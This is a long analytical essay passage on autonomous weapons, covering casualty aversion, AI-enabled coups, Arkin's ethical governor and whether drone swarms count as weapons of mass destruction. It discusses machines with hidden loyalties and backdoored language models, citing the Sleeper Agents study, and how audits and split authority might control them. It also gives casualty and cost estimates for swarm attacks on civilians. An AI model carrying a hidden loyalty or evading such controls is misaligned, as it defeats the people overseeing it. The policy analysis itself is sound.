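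Voters seem to react to casualties. The political scientist John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) compared polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. In both, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties grew tenfold, so going from 100 casualties to 1,000 reduced support as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If that pattern holds for other wars, a government that fought the opening months with machines would avoid the steepest part of the decline. But total casualties can only rise as a war goes on, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of weariness or failure.

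The number of deaths the public will accept also depends on the purpose of the war. In a survey from the late 1990s, Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi asked Americans how many military deaths would be acceptable in several hypothetical missions. The public's average answer was about 6,900 for stabilising a government in Congo and about 29,900 for keeping Iraq from getting weapons of mass destruction. A few very high answers probably inflated both averages, but the gap suggests that casualties are a stronger restraint in wars that voters see as optional.

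James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran survey experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) and found that drones can raise Americans' support for using force, though the effect varied with the mission. Michael Horowitz published two survey experiments on autonomous weapons in 2016 and found that Americans became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect US forces. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) cites this result in the weapons' favour. Respondents in all these experiments were judging hypothetical missions, so the results are better evidence about public attitudes than about whether governments will start more wars.

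The 2011 war in Libya is more direct evidence of how a government behaves when its soldiers face little risk. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The Obama administration continued past the deadline without approval, arguing that the operation did not count as hostilities, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. The low risk to soldiers therefore weakened a legal restraint as well as a political one.

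Machines can also make a crisis easier to calm. Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play war games in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and the players who lost a drone escalated less. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, President Trump called off a planned strike, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make small uses of force more common but less likely to grow into a war.

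Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, similarly argued in a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that a country can accept compensation for lost machines but not for lost soldiers. He added that the casualty argument is not specific to autonomous weapons, because a remotely controlled vehicle protects its crew just as well as an autonomous one. Governments that banned autonomous weapons could therefore still fight without risking soldiers. The Libya and Iran cases support this point, since neither depended on autonomous weapons.

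This reply is mostly right, but a government that steers each of its machines remotely can fight only as large a war as its trained operators can handle. Autonomy would remove that limit. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore leave the temptation in place but limit the size of the war a government could fight without putting its soldiers in danger.

Bogosian also doubted that more frequent wars would mean more deaths. Assuming that half of the people killed in war are civilians, he calculated in an undergraduate paper that robots would increase total casualties only if governments valued the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines at more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought the overall effect could be good or bad, with robots more likely to do good in wars of national security and harm in foreign interventions.

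Whether replacing soldiers with machines would reduce total deaths depends heavily on the type of war. If half of the dead are soldiers and machines replace all the soldiers on both sides, wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose. But usually only the richer side could automate. About 4,500 American service members died in the Iraq War, out of well over 100,000 deaths. Replacing all American troops with machines would have prevented less than 5 percent of the deaths, so an increase of about 5 percent in the number of such wars would cancel out the benefit.

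Casualties don't restrain every leader. Quillette gives the example of Paraguay, which by a high estimate lost 70 percent of its adult men in the war of 1864 to 1870 under the dictator Francisco López. Eliminating military casualties would change little for a ruler who already ignores them. It would matter more in democracies, where voters can punish a government for the deaths of its soldiers.

### The Gatling gun

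Richard Gatling, who patented a hand-cranked gun with rotating barrels in 1862, hoped it would keep soldiers out of danger. In an 1877 letter, he explained that he had watched troops leave Indianapolis for the American Civil War and had seen the wounded, sick and dead come back. Disease killed more of them than battle did. He reasoned that if a gun let one man do the fighting of a hundred, armies could be much smaller, and fewer men would face battle or disease.

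Armies did not shrink after they adopted Gatling's gun and the fully automatic machine guns that followed it. In the First World War they mobilised more than 60 million men. On July 1, 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, more than 19,000 British soldiers died, many of them under machine-gun fire. Gatling had assumed that armies would use his gun to do the same amount of fighting with fewer people, but governments kept the people and bought more firepower.

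In colonial wars, machine guns protected the soldiers who had them. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian force with machine guns and modern artillery lost about 50 soldiers and killed more than 10,000 opponents. Winning with so few losses made conquest easier to justify at home.

The history of the Gatling gun is only a rough guide to what robots will do. Conscription, railways and nationalism probably did more than any gun to enlarge armies. A machine gun also needs a crew near the front, while a robot's operator can be far away and an autonomous weapon may not need an operator. Still, the history is a good reason to doubt that an army will use a labour-saving weapon only to save labour. It also suggests that robots will protect soldiers best when the other side has no robots, and in those wars casualties already restrain the stronger side least.

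### Robots as a moral duty and a deterrent

Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation, which makes the Phantom humanoid robot, says in The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026) that there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". He served in the Marines for 14 years and took part in more than 300 combat missions, but he also has a financial interest in selling the robots.

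The philosopher Bradley Strawser had made a more careful version of this argument about drones in *Moral Predators* (2010). If a mission is justified and a machine can do it as well as a soldier, a commander who sends the soldier anyway risks that soldier's life for no reason. Police already send robots to inspect suspected bombs for this reason. It would be perverse to keep soldiers in danger so that their deaths discourage politicians from going to war, and Bogosian points out that the same reasoning would count against body armour and medics.

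This duty would be hard to reject for a supply run in Ukraine. But it applies only once someone has decided that the mission is justified, and the casualty argument is about how leaders make that decision. The duty also doesn't require autonomy, since a remotely operated robot keeps the soldier just as safe.

LeBlanc's other claim is that giant armies of humanoid robots would cancel out each side's advantage, much as nuclear weapons do, and so make escalation far less likely. This conflicts with his moral argument. Nuclear weapons deter because a country that wins the battle can still lose its cities. If a war between robots destroys only robots, the prospect of it should deter leaders less than the prospect of a war between people. To deter as strongly as nuclear weapons, robot armies would have to threaten something that leaders value more than machines, such as their territory or people.

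LeBlanc partly accepts this. He expects a war of "droid battles" to become an economic conflict in which each side attacks targets such as the other's power supply to break its will, and he considers that better than firebombing a population. It would be better, but it would still harm people, because they work in power stations and factories, and hospitals need electricity. The side that ran out of robots would also have to choose between surrendering and sending people. Robot armies could still deter an attacker by making victory look unlikely or too expensive, as large human armies have done, though that kind of deterrence failed in 1914.

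### Why rulers need soldiers to obey

A ruler who wants to clear a square of protesters can't do it alone. He orders a general, the general orders colonels, and eventually a few thousand people with rifles have to decide whether to shoot. Anyone in the chain can refuse, stall or pretend not to have received the order. Each of them also wonders what the others will do, because a soldier may be executed for refusing alone but treated as a hero if everyone else refuses too.

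Suppose that an attempt to seize power needs ten units and that each commander is 80 percent likely to obey. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If the software that commands all ten units is controlled by one person who is 80 percent likely to obey, the chance is 80 percent. If that person is the ruler, it is close to 100 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent and a ruler's chances with human troops are often better than 11 percent, but the ruler still has to worry about every commander.

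Soldiers who obey an order one day can refuse it the next, which a machine built only to obey would not do. In Petrograd on Sunday, March 11, 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment obeyed orders to fire on demonstrators, and troops killed dozens of people in the city that day. The soldiers spent the night talking about what they had done, and the next morning men from the regiment refused to go out again. They killed their commander and went to neighbouring barracks to persuade other soldiers to join them. Tens of thousands had done so by evening, and the tsar abdicated on March 15.

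In Beijing in 1989, a general's refusal to follow orders did not stop a massacre. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused in May to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. China's leaders replaced him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went in without him on the night of June 3, along with troops from other parts of the country, and soldiers shot their way through the crowds. Estimates of the number killed range from several hundred to several thousand.

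Refusal is therefore unreliable protection. It worked in Petrograd because it spread faster than commanders could punish it, and it failed in Beijing because the leadership could replace one general and call on many other units. But even China's leaders had to find officers who would obey and keep enough soldiers on their side, which they wouldn't have needed to do with an army of obedient machines.

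### Coups without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They describe four ways in which a small group could use military AI to take over a country:

- The machines could openly answer to one person, who orders them to carry out a coup.
- Their developer could build in a secret loyalty, so that they pass every test and then obey someone outside the chain of command.
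- A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take control of them.
- A group could secretly build its own robot army.

The first three are possible only if the state has already deployed autonomous forces. Such forces wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because plotters have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep the rest from intervening.

A command structure could become dangerous without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the military is too rushed to argue. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

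Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), makes the same argument about governments that are already repressive. Autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and most people have limits to how cruel they will be. A large enough drone force could remove that limit and even follow every citizen around. He fears there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports his warning that even one leader might do so. Rivalry between states would not necessarily help, because several powers could each be strong enough to keep the others out and still repress their own people. Amodei also sees legitimate uses for such weapons, including defending Ukraine and Taiwan.

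Nobody could run an army of robots without human help today. Ukraine's robots need mechanics, drivers and people to load them, and if ten million drones needed one technician per hundred, their owner would still depend on 100,000 people. Davidson and his colleagues assume much more advanced AI, including robots that can do manual work as well as people can. Until then, a ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would depend on technicians instead. That could still seriously weaken the check on the ruler's power, because it is probably easier to get someone to change a drone's battery than to shoot a neighbour, and the technician may not know what the drone is for.

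Obedient machines could also prevent some coups. Human soldiers can refuse lawful orders as well as unlawful ones, and generals have overthrown many elected governments. A machine force that reliably obeyed the constitution would not join such a coup. The danger is greatest when the machines obey a particular person, so it matters a great deal who writes their rules and who can change them.

### Robots without fear or revenge

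Soldiers who refuse criminal orders protect civilians, but soldiers also commit many crimes that nobody ordered. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot can hold fire until its target is certain, feels no anger or desire for revenge, and doesn't ignore evidence that contradicts an earlier judgment. It could also record the soldiers around it, which might discourage them from committing or hiding crimes.

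Arkin had good evidence that human soldiers fall short of ethical standards. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About 10 percent admitted to mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting someone or destroying property unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to do so.

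Revenge contributed to the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 Vietnamese villagers in March 1968. Their company had lost men to mines and booby traps in the preceding weeks, and many of the soldiers wanted to get even. Robots would not have had that motive, but purely obedient ones would have followed Lieutenant William Calley's orders to shoot. Some of the soldiers refused, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect the villagers.

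Arkin's answer to unlawful orders is a program he calls an ethical governor, which checks every attack before the robot can fire:

1. The robot's ordinary software proposes an attack on a target.
2. The governor checks the proposal against a list of prohibitions, such as attacks on hospitals or cemeteries, and blocks it if it breaks any of them.
3. It checks that the robot's orders actually require force against this target.
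4. It estimates the harm to civilians, compares it with the military value of the target, and chooses a less destructive weapon or holds fire if the harm would be too great.

A robot with a working governor would be better than an obedient soldier because it would never carry out a criminal order. But the governor can only evaluate data from the robot's sensors. If the software mistakes a surrendering man for an attacker, the robot may kill him even if every later step works as designed. Arkin proposes using such robots alongside soldiers on narrow missions, and he has supported a moratorium on them until they can meet this standard.

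Quillette defends combat robots less cautiously. It argues that an autonomous weapon could have queried the transponder of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which people shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and identified it as a civilian airliner in 50 milliseconds. That might have saved 298 lives, but transponders can fail, and the automated Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 also had identification equipment. Quillette is more persuasive when it argues that a commander can be liable for unlawful acts by robots, just as for those by troops. That would preserve punishment after a crime, but there would still be no soldier who could refuse to commit it.

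Stuart Russell, in *Robots in war* (2016), replied that Arkin tacitly assumes robots would fight in the same places, at the same times and against the same people as soldiers would have. He compared this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. New weapons make new kinds of attack possible, so a lower rate of mistakes does not guarantee fewer victims. In a hypothetical example where soldiers wrongly kill five civilians per 100 missions and robots kill one, an army that sends robots on six times as many missions will kill more civilians.

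American drone strikes are good evidence for Russell's view, although people controlled the drones. The United States carried out more than 400 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, mostly in areas where it was unwilling to send ground troops in large numbers. In many cases there would have been no infantry raid without the drones, so it is misleading to compare each strike with a raid. Even Quillette concedes that autonomous weapons might tempt commanders to go deeper into enemy territory and put more civilians at risk. Robots may also be used away from the battlefield. LeBlanc says Foundation has been in "very close contact" with the US Department of Homeland Security about patrols on the southern border.

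Russell also doubts that armies will always keep a robot's "humanitarian setting" at 100 percent. He argues that if the trained soldiers of democratic countries break the laws of war so often that robots would do better, it is strange to expect dictators and terrorists to program their robots to follow those laws. He considers such weapons well suited to repression because bribes and pleas for mercy do not work on them.

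Arkin could accept all this and still be right about a careful army on a narrow mission. His argument shows that a government that wanted lawful robots might be able to build them, and that they could save lives. But it gives no reason to think that other governments would want them, and it doesn't show that a careful government would keep the same settings if it were losing a war.

### How to keep obedient machines under control

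Davidson and his colleagues would train military AI to follow the law and refuse orders to break it. This would replace the soldier's conscience with something more predictable, but the law is often least clear when it matters most. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the other is acting illegally, and the AI would have to decide whom to obey. A leader could also describe a coup as a lawful emergency measure, and false descriptions can change a machine's behaviour. AI models marked more military targets when researchers called the exercise a video game.

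Forethought more tentatively suggests a simpler rule that would bar autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave any domestic uprising to human forces. Human soldiers could still refuse orders where refusal matters most to a ruler, and the weapons would not have to interpret the whole constitution. The weapons would still have to tell citizens from foreign invaders, and a government could try to describe rebels as foreign agents.

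Splitting authority relies less on the machine's judgment. Officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general who wanted to use thousands of them would need many people's cooperation, as generals do now. Alternatively, any large operation could require approval from several officials, and a court could have the power to veto it. If five officials must all agree and each independently has an even chance of approving an illegal order, the order goes through only about 3 percent of the time. It is much more likely to go through if the ruler who wants it appoints all five. Amodei also suggests involving branches of government other than the executive. Multiple approvals take time, so they are much better suited to sending drones into a city than to shooting down a missile.

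An off switch that works separately from the AI would let someone stop the machines after the other safeguards had failed. But whoever holds the switch would become a target, since an enemy or a group of plotters could use it to disable the army. Buying weapons from several companies would limit what any one company could do with a secret loyalty. This wouldn't help if all the companies used the same AI model to design their weapons, because one compromised model could corrupt all the weapons.

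Secret loyalties are the hardest problem because a machine with one will behave perfectly until it acts on that loyalty. Researchers have already built simple versions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers knew what they had hidden, but an auditor would not know what to look for or whether there was anything to find.

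An audit can succeed if the auditors have enough access. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a model with a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. A military would therefore need far more than the right to test a finished weapon. Davidson and colleagues would also give auditors the training code and its history, and keep a digital fingerprint of each approved model so that inspectors can detect later changes. Each new version would need a new audit, and Ukraine's drone makers have sometimes updated their software within weeks during the war.

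## Can a swarm of autonomous weapons be a weapon of mass destruction?

A single small armed drone is no more destructive than many weapons that infantry already carry. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who objected to Arkin's case for lawful robots, is the main source of the claim that a large swarm of them could belong in the same category as nuclear and chemical weapons. He argues that with autonomous weapons, the number of people an attacker has no longer limits how many it can kill.

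### The scalability argument

Suppose an attacker has N weapons and P people, each person can operate k weapons at a time, and each weapon in use kills h people on average. With ordinary arms, the number of deaths is at most

h × min(N, k × P)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. An attacker with 10,000 rifles and 500 people can fire only 500 rifles at once, so the other 9,500 add nothing. If the weapons select and attack targets by themselves, the number of people drops out and the limit becomes

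h × N

*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, written by campaigners against these weapons, uses the same contrast, pointing out that an army that buys twice as many guns must also recruit twice as many soldiers to do twice the harm. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell compared autonomous weapons to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task as often as necessary.

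The argument doesn't require a swarm in the strict sense, because scalability comes from autonomy. A million drones that each hunted alone, without exchanging information, would escape the manpower limit just as well as a million that cooperated. Cooperation might make them more effective, which would raise h.

Autonomy removes the need for people to aim the weapons, but someone still has to build, store, transport and launch them. Russell and three colleagues therefore went too far in calling scalability "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy", in a passage quoted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). Semi-autonomous weapons can also avoid most of the manpower limit if, as in the earlier example, 28 people approve 10,000 attacks in an hour. The main difference from autonomous weapons is that any of those 28 people could refuse to approve an attack.

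The need for manpower never kept conventional weapons from killing on a huge scale either. In one night in March 1945, about 280 American bombers carrying some 3,000 airmen killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo. The attack needed few people because each bomber had a very high h, but it did need one of the world's largest air forces. Autonomous weapons would matter more because they let a smaller or poorer organisation approach the maximum number of deaths than because they raised it.

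Even if the formula is right, it gives only an upper limit. A swarm becomes a weapon of mass destruction in practice only if four further premises hold:

1. Someone can mass-produce the weapons at a price they can afford.
2. The weapons can reliably find and hit the people they are sent to kill.
3. Defences are too weak to stop most of them.
4. Someone who has the weapons is willing to use them this way.

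The effects of the second and third premises multiply. If an attacker launches 100,000 weapons, half of them get past the defences, and half of those kill one person each, then 25,000 people die. If the defences stop 99 percent of the weapons instead, 500 people die. The attacker could make up for this by launching fifty times as many weapons, but at fifty times the cost.

Poor reliability matters much less than good defences, because malfunctions are unlikely to stop anywhere near 99 percent of the weapons. Russell made this point in a 2022 article about his campaign for a ban. An autonomous weapon is in this respect easier to design than a self-driving car, because an army may be satisfied with a weapon that works 80 percent of the time, whereas mistakes are unacceptable in a car.

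### The *Slaughterbots* debate

Russell tried to make the danger vivid in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that he and the Future of Life Institute showed at a UN weapons meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In the film, an executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills, and his company claims that $25 million worth could wipe out half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. Russell told Crowder that he thought of making a film after a senior Pentagon official assured him there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world, which had never been his concern.

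He also told Crowder that building such a weapon would take good engineering but no research breakthroughs. He guessed that a crash programme like the Manhattan Project could mass-produce it in less than two years.

Paul Scharre, who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, answered in December 2017. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security, he called the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed. His objection was to four other assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

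- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre considered these assumptions "questionable, at best". He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and catch small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He conceded that nobody could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but he thought this was a reason to doubt that a ban would help. Robert Marks, the engineer who quoted him in Mind Matters, also opposed a ban and argued that the answer to each new weapon is newer technology.

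Russell replied in January 2018 with the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark and with Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute. Against Scharre's first objection, they pointed out that manufacturers were already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small drone designed to kill people. But an operator chooses the Switchblade's targets, so its mass production was good evidence that states would buy small lethal drones in quantity and much weaker evidence that they would release them on a city without supervision. According to Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, the reply also argued that states may have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain enough drones for a coordinated attack.

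Scharre responded in February in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), where he wrote that he wanted to clarify the disagreement rather than continue the argument. He observed that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because that depends on politics and on how institutions react.

The two sides never really disagreed about whether such weapons were feasible. They left open whether governments would build them for mass killing, whether defences would keep up and whether terrorists could obtain and use them in large numbers. These were predictions that no argument available in 2018 could have settled.

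In the Crowder interview, Russell said that an attacker with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who were more effective at the time, and that autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands of drones. This remark is closer to Scharre's view than the film is. The small attacks in the film would not need autonomous weapons, and the attack on half a city would need a state's weapons or an organisation with the resources of a state.

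### Kallenborn's case for the label

Zachary Kallenborn's 2020 study for the US Air Force is the most systematic attempt to decide whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction. Since the existing definitions conflict, he asked why people treat weapons of mass destruction as special. He found three reasons and examined whether each applies to swarms.

Swarms can do enough harm to qualify as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), because an attacker can keep adding drones until the swarm passes any threshold. Kallenborn acknowledges that swarms are less lethal than traditional WMD, but the category requires less harm than its name suggests. By his figures, gas killed about 90,000 people in all of the First World War, and nobody disputes that chemical weapons are WMD.

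People condemn WMD as immoral partly because the user can't confine the harm to soldiers, as when wind spreads a gas cloud. On this criterion, Kallenborn counts only armed, fully autonomous swarms as WMD, since a person who chooses each target can spare civilians. A swarm's software would have to tell a rifle from a rake in rain or shadow, then work out whether the person with the rifle is a soldier or a farmer. Mobility adds to the risk for civilians. A gun turret that picks its own targets on the Antarctic sea ice endangers almost nobody, but one with wheels could drive into a research station.

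If weapons are classified by how they kill, a swarm of armed drones is not a weapon of mass destruction. Drones use bullets and explosives, while nuclear, chemical and biological weapons harm people through radiation, poison or disease, which call for special protection and may go on killing after the attack.

Kallenborn decides that passing the first two tests is enough. This is reasonable, but he gives no rule for weighing the three, so a critic who cared most about the third could reject the label without disputing his facts. The result of his second test also depends on the technology. The study describes these swarms as indiscriminate in the near term and says that future software might do better. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn calls them "inherently" unable to tell soldiers from civilians, which the study does not support.

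His evidence on size is also incomplete. He cites Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and says the same number of drones carrying bombs could cause mass casualties. Like the Olympic display, these flights were light shows. They are good evidence that one organisation can launch thousands of drones together, but the drones did not have to search for anything.

If swarms were classed as WMD, American agencies that track such weapons might have to monitor them, and governments might be more willing to intervene against a state that used one. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 percent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria's civil war, but 63 percent favoured it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. Kallenborn suggests considering the scale and target of an attack as well as the weapon. A swarm of 10,000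 drones sent against civilians might justify intervention, while two drones sent against a military base probably would not.

### Why swarms may deter poorly

Kallenborn also considers how well swarms could do the jobs states have given to WMD. He rates them highly for killing large numbers of unprotected people. They could sometimes keep an enemy out of an area, though their batteries limit how long they can stay. A swarm is usually a bad choice for secret assassinations, because the victim would see it coming and investigators could examine any drone that fell.

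He expects swarms to be poor strategic deterrents, meaning weapons whose threatened use keeps an enemy from attacking. A deterrent has to be reliable, and far more defences exist against drones than against nuclear weapons. One inventory he cites listed 537 counter-drone systems on the market.

Some people who discuss drones expect swarms to appeal most to weak states, which could use them to threaten a stronger enemy with unacceptable losses. If a state could launch a million drones and only a tenth got through, the enemy would still face up to 100,000 hits. But the drones would probably share the same software and radios, so a defender who found one weakness might stop nearly all of them at once. Neither side could know in advance whether 10 percent of the drones would get through or almost none, so a government that wanted to rely on such a threat would be tempted to demonstrate it first.

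Kallenborn thinks only nuclear weapons deter especially well, so a swarm's weak deterrence does not count against calling it a WMD. That weakness does suggest that swarms would be most useful to governments fighting an insurgency or their own citizens, since swarms fail against a prepared army but work against people with no protection.

### Swarms that choose their victims well

Poor discrimination between targets is a weak basis for Kallenborn's classification of drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, because better software could fix it and make the swarms more dangerous. The drones in *Slaughterbots* are frightening because they can identify their intended victims by face. Scharre noted that they are fairly discriminate, and he wasn't sure a ban would cover them.

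Russell writes that a properly programmed swarm could kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic or religious group. It would leave no radioactive crater and would not ruin valuable property. Attacks could also escalate from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing a threshold as obvious as a nuclear explosion.

"Discriminate" has two meanings. To an engineer, a weapon discriminates if it can tell one kind of person from another. The laws of war also require the attacker to spare civilians. A swarm that killed only members of one religion would discriminate very well in the engineer's sense but would still violate the laws of war. Kallenborn warns that "particularly nefarious states" might want swarms for genocide, but his second test, as he applies it, mostly concerns software that can't tell people apart.

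It would be better to base the label on how many people a swarm could kill and how few people would be needed to order and carry out the killing. A weapon would then never leave the category by becoming more accurate. This test would also distinguish a swarm from an army with rifles, which can kill as many people but needs far more participants.

In the 1994 Rwandan genocide, killers with machetes, clubs and guns murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part. The organisers had to recruit, threaten or persuade all of them. Some Rwandans refused and hid their neighbours. With enough autonomous weapons, a government would not need most of these participants, though it would still need some way to identify the victims.

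Identification would be harder than the film suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 of a city's million inhabitants belong to a persecuted group, and that software recognises 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would select 45,000 members of the group and 47,500 other people. More than half the victims would be people outside the group, perhaps including the government's own supporters. This might restrain some governments, but a regime that mainly wanted to terrorise the city might accept it.

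### A million deaths as the threshold

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke used a much higher threshold than Kallenborn. In a book chapter written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they asked whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe. They defined this as at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, over a period ranging from minutes to several years. They concluded that near-term autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause such a catastrophe on their own.

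One reason to count a drone swarm as a weapon of mass destruction is that it might cause as many casualties as a nuclear warhead at a similar cost. Aguirre estimates that a drone might cost as little as $100. If half the attacks succeed, killing or injuring 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones, which cost $20 million. Aguirre doubles this to $40 million to allow for delivery. A nuclear warhead of roughly Hiroshima's size could also cause around 100,000 casualties, and estimates for one North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million.

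Maas and colleagues judge that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing WMD, "but not dramatically so". This depends heavily on the $100 price. At the $900 assumed earlier for a small piloted drone, Aguirre's calculation would give $360 million. The warhead estimates also leave out many costs, including the missile, and a state starting from nothing has to pay for a nuclear programme and obtain material that other governments watch closely. A swarm could therefore be attractive to a government that can't get nuclear weapons, even if it is poor value for one that already has them.

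Their other main reason was the small scale of military production. They cited a 2019 forecast from the defence analysts Jane's that militaries worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Consumers bought around 5 million drones in 2020 alone. Maas and colleagues accepted that a globally catastrophic attack might become possible if the whole commercial drone industry switched to making weapons, but they did not expect that to happen soon.

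Turchin had reached a similar conclusion by listing the conditions for a catastrophe. Drones would have to cost less than a dollar each, defences would have to fall behind, and militaries would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians. More general AI would also have to arrive late, because otherwise it would be the greater danger. He thought swarms alone probably could not end humanity, but that they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war.

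These estimates are compatible with Kallenborn's, because a swarm could be a weapon of mass destruction without threatening the whole world. Kallenborn, whom Maas and colleagues quote on this, thinks a swarm could match the bomb dropped on Hiroshima but not most modern nuclear weapons. That bomb killed about 140,000 people in one city, which is too few deaths and too small an area to meet the test for a global catastrophe.

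### Production and defences since 2025

The argument that too few drones could be built is out of date. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, about a thousand times the number of attack drones that Jane's had expected all the world's militaries to buy in ten years. Its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones in 2025. Aguirre's assumptions imply that it would take 2 million drones to cause a million casualties, and a country at war can now make that many airframes in months.

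Most of those drones need pilots, but their numbers make a large autonomous arsenal more plausible than it was when Maas and colleagues wrote. A state with millions of piloted drones has already built the factories, which is slow work. Once the software for autonomy works, copying it to more drones costs almost nothing, although they might still need better cameras and processors.

Aguirre's success rate looks optimistic compared with results from the same war. Ukraine claims that Russia suffered roughly 400,000 killed and wounded in 2025. If Ukraine used about 4 million drones that year and they caused all of those casualties, it took about ten drones to kill or wound one soldier. At that rate, a million deaths would take well over 10 million drones. An attack on a city would probably need fewer, because civilians are much easier to hit than soldiers in trenches, but this is the only evidence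 from drone use on a comparable scale.

The evidence on defences is mixed. In 2017, Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasures, though he mentioned a naval laser that could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time. In June 2025, Iran launched about 1,000 drones at Israel, and Israel reported that nearly all failed to hit anything. But these were large aircraft that had to fly for hours towards one of the world's best-defended countries. In Ukraine, both armies use jammers, guns, nets and interceptor drones, yet small drones still cause most of the casualties. Scharre was right that countermeasures would appear, but his reference to "chicken wire" greatly understated how much they would cost and how often they would fail.

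Civilians have much less protection than armies. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson, in southern Ukraine, and that these attacks were crimes against humanity. The attacks had killed almost 150 people since July 2024. This is strong evidence for the fourth premise, that someone would use such weapons against civilians. The death toll is also consistent with Russell's view that the need for pilots limits the scale of killing, but it may have been limited by other things too, since many residents had fled or stayed indoors and Russian commanders had other uses for their drones.

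Defending cities in peacetime raises other problems. Russell pointed out that a defender relying on friendly swarms would have to station them nearly everywhere an attack might come. In Lawfare, the computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver called defence against drones a hard research problem and urged governments to fund it before they need the results. He noted that much military equipment is secret, so governments can't spread it across cities or put it in police cars.

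A limited supply of drones is no longer a good reason to rule out a swarm attack on a city. For a catastrophe across several regions, the verdict of Maas and colleagues still seems right. An attacker would have to get millions of weapons to several parts of the world, and the states most capable of doing so already have nuclear weapons, which would cause such a catastrophe faster and more reliably.

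### Does it take any new technology?

A 2026 essay for national security readers argued that drone weapons of mass destruction need no new technology. It claimed that small airframes, indoor navigation and software that tracks people all exist and only have to be combined cheaply. Armies still use pilots because a drone on a battlefield has to distinguish enemies from friends and see through camouflage. A weapon meant to kill civilians indiscriminately could do without most of that ability. The essay predicted that the ordinary contest between drones and jammers would push states towards autonomy until they had built a new kind of WMD almost by accident.

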